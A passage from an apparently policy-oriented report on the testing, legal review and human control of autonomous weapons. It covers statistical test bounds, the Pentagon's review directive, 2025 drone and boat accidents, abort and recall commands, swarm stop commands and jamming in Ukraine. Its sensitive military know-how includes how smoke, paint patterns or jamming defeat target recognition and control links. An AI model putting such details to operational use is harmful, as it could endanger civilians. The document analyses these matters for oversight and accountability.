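What counts as a trial also matters, because the drones in the worked example inspected 200 civilian vehicles in one mission. Testing them on 300 such vehicles without a false alarm would barely rule out the drones' false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 3,000 vehicles and no false alarms, the expected number of wrong engagements would be no more than 0.2 per mission, or one in every five missions, if the battlefield resembled the test.

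### Why the battlefield breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions as actual use. Military tests tend to violate both assumptions.

Trials are not independent when the same conditions affect their outcomes. Suppose testers fly ten sorties a day for 30 days, and each day's light and haze determine whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The testers have 300 results but only 30 independent ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

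The second assumption can cause a larger error. Suppose a recogniser fails 0.1 percent of the time in clear air and 20 percent of the time in smoke, and the test range never has smoke. More trials there will bring the bound on its failure rate closer to 0.1 percent, even if a tenth of the encounters in battle involve smoke and the real rate is about 2.1 percent. An enemy who notices the weakness will make more smoke, and the rate will climb towards 20 percent.

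Testers can respond by sampling each set of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather and two of light make 24 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each takes about 7,200 trials without a failure, not counting any tests with decoys. Having a hostile team hunt for failures is often more useful. The team may find the smoke problem in an afternoon, but its results will not give a failure rate because it deliberately chooses unusual cases.

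Weapons can perform much worse in battle than on the test range. Anduril, an American defence company, has acknowledged that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's explanation that intense electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had been through years of testing before its batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

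A clean test record is good evidence of how the weapon behaves under the test conditions. Commanders can rely on that evidence if they use the weapon only in those conditions, which is another reason to set narrow mission parameters.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no international body checks it.

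The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development of an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, and a full review before the weapon enters service. They must also review modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Legal reviewers can assess a rifle mostly from its design, but for an autonomous weapon they also need test data. A weapon is unlawful if its users can't direct it at a military objective, and whether they can direct an autonomous weapon depends on its error rates in a particular environment. Every weakness in the statistics is therefore also a weakness in the legal review. A sensible reviewer might approve a weapon for the open sea, where it was tested and there is little civilian traffic, but refuse it for a port. The review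 takes place before anyone has planned an attack, so a commander still has to judge each attack.

### The senior review and its exceptions

American autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. In the second, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that its operators have adequate training, and that a monitoring system is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could cause failures.

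The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, supervised local defences, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment from the review. The armed services must document that an exemption applies. A Pentagon working group will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or defence agency asks.

People outside the department cannot easily tell how well the review process works. As Human Rights Watch notes, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. From the public evidence, the US military may not have tried to field a weapon that needed the review, or the services may have applied the exemptions broadly.

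The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for urgent military need if any of four senior officials requests it. Human Rights Watch regards this waiver as a loophole. Testing and legal review are still required, but in an emergency the people who want the weapon quickly would also be running the tests, without senior officials checking their work.

### The South African gun accident

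In October 2007 a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen others during a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training ground. A military spokesman said the gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, seemed to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably.

The military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, although early news coverage had suggested a software fault. The accident is often cited as a case of a robot attacking its own side, but there is no good evidence that the gun's software selected the soldiers as targets. It is a better example of the difficulty of stopping a faulty gun than of mistaken recognition. A burst from such a gun is over before anyone can reach a switch, and a software safeguard may not help if the broken part is mechanical. For this kind of failure, it helps more to keep people out of the places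 where the barrels could point, and to fit physical stops that limit how far the gun can turn.

### Boats and drones in 2025

The American test failures reported in 2025 involved basic functions, such as staying in the air, staying in place, and getting one company's software to work with another company's boat. None involved a weapon choosing the wrong target.

In May, more than a dozen uncrewed Navy boats running Anduril's Lattice software shut down to idle because they had not followed their instructions. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises that report. A hostile blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, adds that the boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that personnel spent the night towing them in, although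 the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril attributed the shutdown to a software fault, which it says engineers fixed before testing resumed. The designers presumably intended the boats to idle after such a fault, but doing so was still hazardous with other vessels nearby.

On 23 June, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, crews were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. Evidently nothing in the boat enforced this rule.

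In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. BlackSea built one of the boats and its rival Saronic built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

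Reuters reported that both the June and July accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error. According to its source, these included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. This kind of fault is easy to miss if each company tests only its own part. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product. Reuters did not establish that L3Harris's software had caused either accident.

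Aircraft had trouble too. In January, an Anduril Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that in November an Altius, a drone that can carry munitions, nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after a plane released it in a demonstration over Florida, and that a second one spiralled down in a separate test. On the day of the Florida demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

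An Anduril spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In its longer reply, as Chomsky recounts it, the company describes an Altius trial in which a software issue made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team paused, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. That doesn't sound like the problem that made a drone crash into the ground, and the company gives no cause for that crash in its reply.

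Anduril is right that a company that never fails in testing is probably not testing hard enough, but its defence would be stronger if it said how many test flights there had been. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed, and a total of 2,000 flying hours is not enough to calculate a failure rate. If there had been 300 comparable flights with only those two crashes, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2 percent. But the company kept changing the drone over several years of flights, so even a full count would combine results from different versions.

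### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation provides an independent check on this testing. Congress set it up in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons (quoted in Defense News, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites unnamed sources who said another reason for the cuts was the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence project.

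Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. A defence official told Defense News that it had 82 civilians, the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts, and the letter from Warren's office cites GAO for a figure of 126. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a cut of nearly 100 posts, which fits the highest figure. The sources agree better about the size of the office after the cut. It had 30 civilian posts in June 2025, and GAO's table shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5.

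The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may have influenced their views. The loss of access to test data for about two months is easier to verify.

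The gap is widest on the Pentagon's fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons whichever route they take, but the office doesn't evaluate the results for programmes it doesn't oversee.

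The office may not have given cheap drones much attention even before the cuts. The more serious loss for them could be in its work on standards. Under the directive, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing of all autonomous weapons and sets standards for collecting data once the weapons are in use. Outsiders can also see less of its work, because by the end of July 2026 it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protest from Congress.

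Pressure to move faster kept growing through the autumn. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo criticized the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). By December officials had near-term deadlines for setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Meanwhile, a Senate panel had approved its own rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

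There is a serious argument for fielding weapons quickly. When the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a weapon that spends two years in testing has been proven only against outdated jamming by the time it arrives. Meanwhile, troops may die because they don't have it. Field use also exposes the weapon to conditions that no test range can reproduce. Anduril argues that an "85 percent solution" now is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

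Whether that is true depends on what goes wrong in the other 15 percent. A drone that falls into an empty field on 15 flights out of 100 wastes money, and an army can reasonably accept that. A drone that attacks 15 out of every 100 civilian vehicles it sees would make 30 wrong engagements in the worked example. An army can reasonably hurry the tests of range, endurance and hit rate, where failure mostly harms the army itself, but it should be much more reluctant to cut the tests of false alarms, limits and stop commands. It's also unclear how much time the cuts will save. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly, and argued that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery.

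### Withdrawing a type

Some faults will get through any testing. Armed forces have long grounded aircraft types and suspended batches of ammunition after accidents, and the same chain of command applies to autonomous weapons. A commander can forbid a unit to use a weapon, the service that owns it can suspend it everywhere, and the defence secretary can order either. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding and adopts the principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It does not name an official who must suspend a faulty type or set a number of failures that would trigger a suspension. A buyer can also pause a contract, as happened with L3Harris, which can stop new work but does not withdraw boats already in use.

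Before a faulty type can be withdrawn, somebody has to notice the fault. If a type fails in 1 percent of launches, a unit that launches 50 of them has a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure at all, and a unit that sees one may attribute it to bad luck. The pattern appears only when somebody collects reports from many units. With loitering munitions, the explosion on impact usually destroys the evidence, and the unit may never learn what the weapon hit.

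A software fault is present in every copy of the weapon, unlike a fault in one batch of shells. If an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of paint makes the recogniser accept a bus as a target, the trick works on the whole fleet the same day. But one update can also repair the whole fleet.

The repaired weapon then has to be tested again. If it originally needed a senior review and the change is large enough, it also needs a new senior review. People can disagree about what counts as large enough, and many small updates could together make a weapon very different from the version officials approved without any one of them requiring a new review. Anduril told Reuters that its teams in Ukraine "push software updates in real time". Even 3,000 trials of the old version without a failure can't guarantee how the new one will behave. In practice, testers rerun the old cases automatically, add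 the one that failed, and accept some risk on the rest.

Recall gets much harder once weapons have gone abroad. The directive lets the United States sell autonomous weapons under its ordinary export procedures, and Human Rights Watch objects that the country then loses exclusive control of them. Anduril says it has sent hundreds of its Altius drones to Ukraine, the company's founder delivered a first batch to Taiwan in August 2025, and Britain arranged a further supply for the Ukrainian navy. If the American military grounded the Altius, those governments could keep flying it. The manufacturer could warn them, offer a fix and perhaps withhold spare parts, but a country at war might well choose to use a drone with a known fault rather than go without.

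Nobody can recall a captured weapon. The directive calls for anti-tamper protection in proportion to the harm that unauthorised users could do, which may delay an enemy who wants to reuse the weapon or study its target profile. A weapon could also be designed to stop working unless its owner periodically renews an electronic key. That would cover captured weapons and, if the buyer agreed, exported ones. Buyers have a reason to refuse, since the seller could then disarm them during a war.

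## How can a weapon be stopped or redirected after launch?

Grounding a faulty type of weapon only prevents further launches. Someone can stop a weapon already in the air only if a command reaches it in time and it was designed to respond. Many weapons cannot respond to such a command, but the makers of some others say their weapons can turn aside seconds before impact.

### Six ways to intervene

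The commands "abort", "recall" and "stop" each require different things of the weapon and of the link (the radio or satellite connection to the operator), though people often use the terms interchangeably.

| Command | Effect | What the weapon needs | What the link needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Cancels one engagement | Enough height, speed and control to break off | To work until shortly before impact |
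| Recall | Ends the mission and brings the weapon back or to a safe place | Fuel for the trip and a way to land or stop | To reach the weapon while it still has that fuel |
| Retasking | Gives the weapon a new target or area | Navigation that accepts new instructions in flight | Capacity for the new data, and preferably a reply |
| Override | Replaces one of the system's decisions with a human one | A point at which it accepts human input | To carry information to the person and the decision back |
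| Deactivation | Leaves the weapon unable to engage | A way to disarm itself or cut its firing circuit | One short message, or none if a timer does it |
| Self-destruction | Destroys the weapon | A destruct charge or similar device | One short, very secure message, or none if it is automatic |

A weapon may support only one of these commands. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, has an abort function that the company calls "wave-off". But its crew can't bring it home, because Switchblades can't be recovered or reused, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*.

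Redirecting a weapon in flight can serve as an abort if a harmless impact point is within reach. On 9 September 2015, an uncrewed coalition aircraft released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria, and a motorcycle then approached. The crew decided to "shift cold", which means sending a weapon to a different impact point mid-flight, and the weapon came down in an empty field. The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* quotes the Pentagon's account.

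### What "cease fire" leaves in the air

The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2020) defines short radio orders agreed on by the American services. "Abort" means ending an attack before weapons release, which is narrower than the meaning in the table. "Cease engagement" and "cease fire" both let missiles in flight continue to their targets. Of these four orders, only "hold fire", which is for emergencies, includes destroying missiles in flight.

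Suppose an air-defence battery launches a missile at an aircraft and then learns that the aircraft is friendly. "Cease fire" prevents a second launch but does not affect the first missile. "Hold fire" also requires the first missile to be destroyed in flight, which is possible only if it has a destruct device and a working link. According to the guide, "hold fire" and "cease engagement" may mean something different in NATO usage, which is a hazard in a multinational battery. A button labelled "stop" on a drone operator's tablet could have any of these meanings, and the operator needs to know which before take-off.

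### One command, step by step

An operator supervising a loitering munition that has selected a truck might see on the camera feed that civilians are climbing into the back. The operator then has to decide whether this is reason enough to stop the attack before sending an abort command. This decision can take a while if the software has been right many times before.

When the weapon receives an abort command, it checks that the command comes from an authorised sender and that it is new, because an enemy could replay a recorded one. The software may also check whether the current phase of flight allows an abort. If the command passes these checks, the weapon breaks off, disarms itself if it can, and flies to a safe state, such as circling at a set height. It should then report what it has done. Without that report, the operator can't tell whether to send the command again or start warning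 people on the ground.

Armed forces already face a trade-off between speed and security when they stop attacks by voice. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, explains that a ground team and its supporting aircraft may agree that anyone can call off an attack by saying "abort" three times in plain speech, or they may agree on a code beforehand. One of the check-in forms in the U.S. Marine Corps' *NATO Close Air Support Formats* has lines for an authentication code and an abort code. The American list of radio words includes "gingerbread", which means that the speaker suspects somebody is imitating a friendly voice.

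A computer can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second, so authentication need not add much delay. Deciding who should hold the keys is harder. If only the launching crew can stop the weapon, a soldier who sees civilians in danger has to reach that crew first, but if every soldier nearby can stop it, the enemy can too by capturing a single radio.

There is a good case for making an attacking weapon easier to stop than to fire. An unnecessary abort wastes a sortie, but failing to abort when needed may kill people, such as those in a truck that should not have been hit. The argument is much weaker for a ship's missile defences, because stopping them by mistake could let a missile sink the ship, and for self-destruction, because nobody can undo it.

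### The time budget

An abort can succeed only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to act < time to impact

The time to impact is roughly the remaining distance divided by the weapon's speed. Suppose a munition is 2 km from its target and flying at 50 metres per second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. If noticing a problem takes 10 seconds, deciding what to do 15, sending the command 2 and carrying it out 3, the whole process takes 30 seconds. The munition covers 1,500 metres in that time, so the process must start while it is still at least 1,500 metres from the target.

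A weapon flying at 250 metres per second covers the same 2 km in 8 seconds, which is too little time for the 30-second process. Sending the command and acting on it take 5 of those seconds, which leaves the operator 3 seconds to see the problem and decide. To have the full 30 seconds, the operator would have to begin at 7.5 km.

In this example the human steps take 25 of the 30 seconds. Making the radio and the autopilot twice as fast would save 2.5 seconds, or 125 metres at the slower speed. Halving the decision time would save 375 metres.

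The operator can only respond once evidence of a problem appears, which may be long after launch. If a bus turns into the street when the slower munition is 1,000 metres away, only 20 seconds remain before impact, and the operator is too late even though the abort function works.

How late a weapon can be redirected also depends on the manoeuvre it has to make. If drag and gravity are ignored, a weapon that can turn with an acceleration of three times gravity can move its impact point 100 metres sideways in about 2.6 seconds, whether it is flying at 50 or 250 metres per second. Pulling out of a vertical dive into level flight takes about 2.7 seconds at the lower speed, but more than 13 seconds and 2 km of height at the higher one. A fast weapon might therefore have time to divert into an empty field but not to circle back for another look at the target.

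The information may also have to pass through several people. In August 2021 an American drone fired a Hellfire missile in Kabul and killed an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, and other civilians, after as many as six drones had followed him for eight hours. SOFREP's *The CIA Warned the Military Seconds After the US Missile That Killed …* reports that, according to anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, the CIA sent an urgent warning about children at the site seconds after the launch. At Shaddadi the aircrew could react to the motorcycle directly, but a warning from another agency has to reach the crew before they can act on it. It is unclear whether a direct line to the crew would have been fast enough.

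The easiest way to gain time is to check the target before the final approach. AeroVironment says the Switchblade 600 can fly up to 80 km and make several orbits to confirm the target before it attacks (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). The operator can take a minute to think while the drone circles, and the only drawbacks are battery use and the risk that the target leaves or shoots the drone down.

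*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) also separates the abort function from the time available to use it. It rates human control of cyber weapons on five dimensions, including "override" and "time". Override scores 0 if no abort path exists, 0.5 if the path needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The time score depends on the interval between when people can see an action and when it becomes irreversible. Override has a weight of 0.30 and time only 0.10, so a weapon that scored zero for time and full marks on everything else would get 0.90 out of 1, although nobody could ever use its abort function. The paper does call for checking each dimension as well as the total. For a physical weapon, those separate checks would have to matter more than the total, because an abort function and the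 time to use it can't substitute for each other.

### What five real weapons allow

| Weapon | What people can stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile, Block IV or V | The attack on the original target, by sending the missile elsewhere | Until it lacks the link, fuel or time to turn |
| Switchblade 600 loitering munition | One attack, with the option of another | Seconds before impact, according to its maker |
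| Fire-and-forget missile with no link | The launch | The moment of launch |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Further firing | At any time, but shells already in the air fly on |
| Simple landmine | Nothing, by command | Until somebody arms it |

The Tomahawk missile shows how much control a good link can give operators after launch, although it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here because people choose its targets. Since 2004, operators have been able to reprogram it in flight over a two-way satellite link. They can send it to any of 15 alternate targets stored on board or to any GPS coordinates, or have it loiter, according to *Tomahawk*, a page from the US Navy's air systems command (NAVAIR). In a 2015 test, a missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley photographed the ground, sent the picture to fleet headquarters, loitered and followed an order to change target. Shephard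 Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) adds that controllers at several headquarters can redirect multiple missiles at once.

The Navy wanted this ability mainly so that it could hit better targets. When the missile entered service, its programme manager cited "targeting flexibility", and the other advertised benefit was that the missile could loiter until a more valuable target appeared (DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*). Operators can use the same link to prevent a mistake, but they need a harmless place to send the missile. It can't land, so loitering only delays the need for one. If all 15 stored alternates are enemy buildings, somebody has to find the coordinates of an empty place while the missile is in flight.

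AeroVironment makes stronger claims for the Switchblade. The company says operators can abort "at any time", and Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* repeats its claim that they can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". That is plausible for an operator who has already noticed the problem and decided to stop. But Tan writes that operators of earlier versions had to give up control at the final dive, and that those versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection. The company may have changed the design, or its claim may apply only while the connection holds.

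In a 2023 interview that Tan cites, Anduril's chief executive said the operator of an Altius drone makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has identified a potential target. It is unclear from this statement how long after approving an engagement the operator can withdraw that approval.

A crew cannot stop or redirect a fire-and-forget missile that has no data link after launch, even if it learns something that legally obliges it to cancel the attack. The Department of Defense can still class such a missile as semi-autonomous, yet it expects operators of a supervised autonomous weapon to be able to end an engagement even after the weapon has failed. A supervised autonomous weapon can therefore be much easier to stop than a semi-autonomous one, although it is classed as more autonomous.

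A Phalanx gun shoots roughly 75 rounds a second. If each shell takes about two seconds to reach its target, around 150 may still be in the air when the crew switches off automatic fire. Commanders exercise much of their control beforehand. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes three tools for managing air defences, including land-based Phalanx guns: warning conditions, fire control orders such as "cease fire", and a weapons control status, which tells crews how freely they may shoot. Senior commanders can delegate authority over all three to the tactical level, which saves time when a crew needs a quick decision.

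Some mines have a wire or radio control that lets a soldier switch them on and off, but an ordinary mine has neither.

### What counts as a safe state

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk civilian AI system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state" (quoted by Nayak and colleagues). A factory robot is usually safe once it halts, but an aircraft that halts in flight falls, along with any warhead it is carrying.

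An airborne weapon can do several things after an abort, and each has drawbacks. It can climb and circle, which gives people time to think but uses fuel. It can fly home if it is able to land, but the ground crew must then handle a weapon that may still be armed. It can dive into open ground, where it will either explode or leave live explosives that someone could find. Or it can blow itself up in the air and scatter debris, which is tolerable over a desert but not over a town.

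Crews of remotely piloted aircraft face similar choices after breakdowns. Stars and Stripes' *‘Catastrophic’ fuel leak forced Air Force to down costly drone over Africa* (2021) describes an MQ-9 Reaper that lost fuel for about three hours. An hour after the first alert, the crew concluded that the aircraft couldn't get home and began planning a crash that would make the wreck hard for hostile parties to recover. When the fuel ran out, the pilot glided the aircraft towards a chosen impact point. In August 2025 another MQ-9 lost its engine on the way back to base in the Middle East. A U.S. Air Force accident report records that the aircraft was "demolished on site", at a loss of $23.6 million, and that nobody was hurt in the crash.

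Bringing a weapon down on a remote hillside protects bystanders but gives an enemy plenty of time to collect the parts, so the safest place for people isn't always the best place for protecting the technology.

The best default also depends on the phase of flight, because an engine setting that suits a drone in the air could be wrong for one stopping on a runway. In August 2023 a ground station lost its uplink to an MQ-9 seconds after the drone had touched down. Automatic logic meant for a fast-moving aircraft then took over the engine, according to a U.S. Air Force report, which put the loss at $21.5 million.

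A weapon at sea can stop without falling, but it may drift. The Navy's uncrewed boats that shut down to idle in May 2025 were a hazard to other vessels, and a boat full of explosives would be more dangerous. It could anchor, but the enemy might board it. It could also sink itself, which would prevent a collision but leave the explosives on the seabed. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines already restricts drifting weapons. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss.

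A ground vehicle has the simplest safe state, since it can brake, lock its gun and wait. But it may block a road, and soldiers have to recover it before the enemy does. Bomb-disposal teams have to treat a silent weapon as live because nobody can be sure from a distance that it is disarmed.

A mine can stop working without being destroyed. A 1996 protocol to the CCW sets design standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days. After 120 days, no more than 10 should still work, but the rest of those 1,000 would still contain explosives and look exactly like the working ones.

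Late arming helps because the crash should be less dangerous if the operator calls off the flight before the weapon arms. AeroVironment says that a person must complete an arming sequence before a Switchblade can attack. Once a fuze has armed, the designers need a reliable way to disarm it, and many fuzes have none.

### An aborted attack and an ended mission

After an abort, a loitering munition may go back to searching. AeroVironment advertises this as an advantage because the operator can order another attack on the same target or a different one. Its Switchblade should not attack again until the operator gives that order. An autonomous weapon needs no such order, so it could select the same target again a minute later, because the target still matches the profile and the abort does not change the recognition software.

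After an operator aborts an attack on a truck, the weapon may select the same truck again. To prevent this, the abort command has to exclude the truck from further attack, and the weapon has to keep track of it. If the truck passes behind a building, the software may treat it as a new vehicle when it comes out. Excluding an area is more dependable but also protects any real targets there.

Whether an abort is enough depends on the reason for it. If a passer-by has wandered too close to a real tank, the operator can abort and attack later. If the software has mistaken a civilian truck for a tank, it will probably make the same mistake with the next truck of that model, so the operator should recall or deactivate the weapon, along with any others running the same software. Often the operator won't know the reason in time. The American radio codes also have an order for this, "check fire", which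 means to pause firing immediately. A drone can pause by climbing and circling for as long as its fuel lasts.

Ending a mission doesn't necessarily cancel an attack already under way. A "cease fire" order doesn't stop missiles already in the air, and a recall might take effect only after the weapon has finished its current engagement. Designers can avoid that delay by making every recall abort the current engagement first.

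### Stopping a swarm

A stop command for a swarm has to reach every drone in it. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving a message, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 receive it is only about 36 percent, and on average one drone misses it and flies on. Sending the message three times raises the chance to 99.7 percent if the failures are independent. But if a hill or a jammer blocks the first message to a drone, it will probably block the other two.

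The operator's attention is also limited. In the time-budget example, noticing, sending and acting took 15 of the 40 seconds, which left 25 for decisions that took 15 seconds each. If two drones begin bad attacks at the same moment, the operator has time to judge only one. Tan notes that Anduril promotes its Lattice software as a way for one person to command whole teams of drones. The operator can stop the whole team with a single decision, but that also cancels the good attacks, which a commander under fire may be reluctant to do.

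The drones' cooperation can also defeat a stop command. In a useful swarm, when the enemy shoots down a drone, another takes over its target. If the software treats an aborted drone as a lost one, it will send a replacement to the same civilian truck. The command therefore has to cancel the target for the whole group and reach every drone. Redirecting several Tomahawks is simpler because each missile flies to the target that people gave it and doesn't take over another missile's target.

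In swarms that pass messages from drone to drone, the first drones to receive a stop command may cut off the others if they land before passing it on. It is safer for each drone to break off its attack, pass the command on, and wait for its neighbours to reply before leaving. Drones heading for the same landing site also need separate heights or arrival times, or they may collide.

The operator needs a reply from every drone, because one that doesn't answer may have crashed, may have stopped with a broken transmitter, or may still be searching for targets. If 19 of the 20 have answered, the operator still has to warn people on the ground about the last one until its fuel must have run out.

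## What does the weapon do when it loses contact?

A drone that stops responding to its operator may be working properly but out of contact. What it does then is called its lost-link behaviour. Someone has to choose this behaviour before launch, because nobody can change it once the link is lost.

The choice is difficult because militaries most want autonomy where the enemy jams radio signals or where signals arrive too slowly. An operator with a good link has less need of autonomy because they can fly the weapon by hand. A recall order is least likely to arrive when the link is bad and the weapon has to act alone. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how this works in practice.

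### What jamming did in Ukraine

A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and much larger ones disrupt whole areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too, and a hill can also block the signal.

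Jamming most affected first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching a video feed. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) write in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that interference has made countless drones on both sides fall out of the sky before reaching their targets. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots managed only 30 to 50 percent. Jamming was one of several causes of failure, along with moving targets and signal delays of two to three seconds.

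One way to deal with a lost link was automatic terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks the software on to it. The drone then steers itself and no longer needs the link. A widely used module called the VGI-9 also helps on the way there. When interference starts, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through the jamming.

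CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones can now do the job that used to take eight or nine. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on the rates, but the figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment. The gain over a highly skilled pilot would be much smaller. "Success" means reaching the target the pilot chose, even if that was the wrong target.

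The other answer was to replace the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam. By September 2026, such drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The share may be different in other forces.

With an intact cable, the pilot can turn the drone away until just before impact, but with a radio and a lock-on, the last chance to abort comes before the drone enters the jamming. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a pilot who learns of a mistake during those seconds can do nothing about it. Cables would therefore be better on humanitarian grounds, but they can snag or break, and they are hardly practical for a drone that flies 200 km.

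### How far autonomy has spread

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS, and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, or about 0.5 percent of that total. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half of that year's purchases, or about a million drones. It probably fell well short, since Pavlov and Hunder wrote in November 2025 that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of AI guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones.

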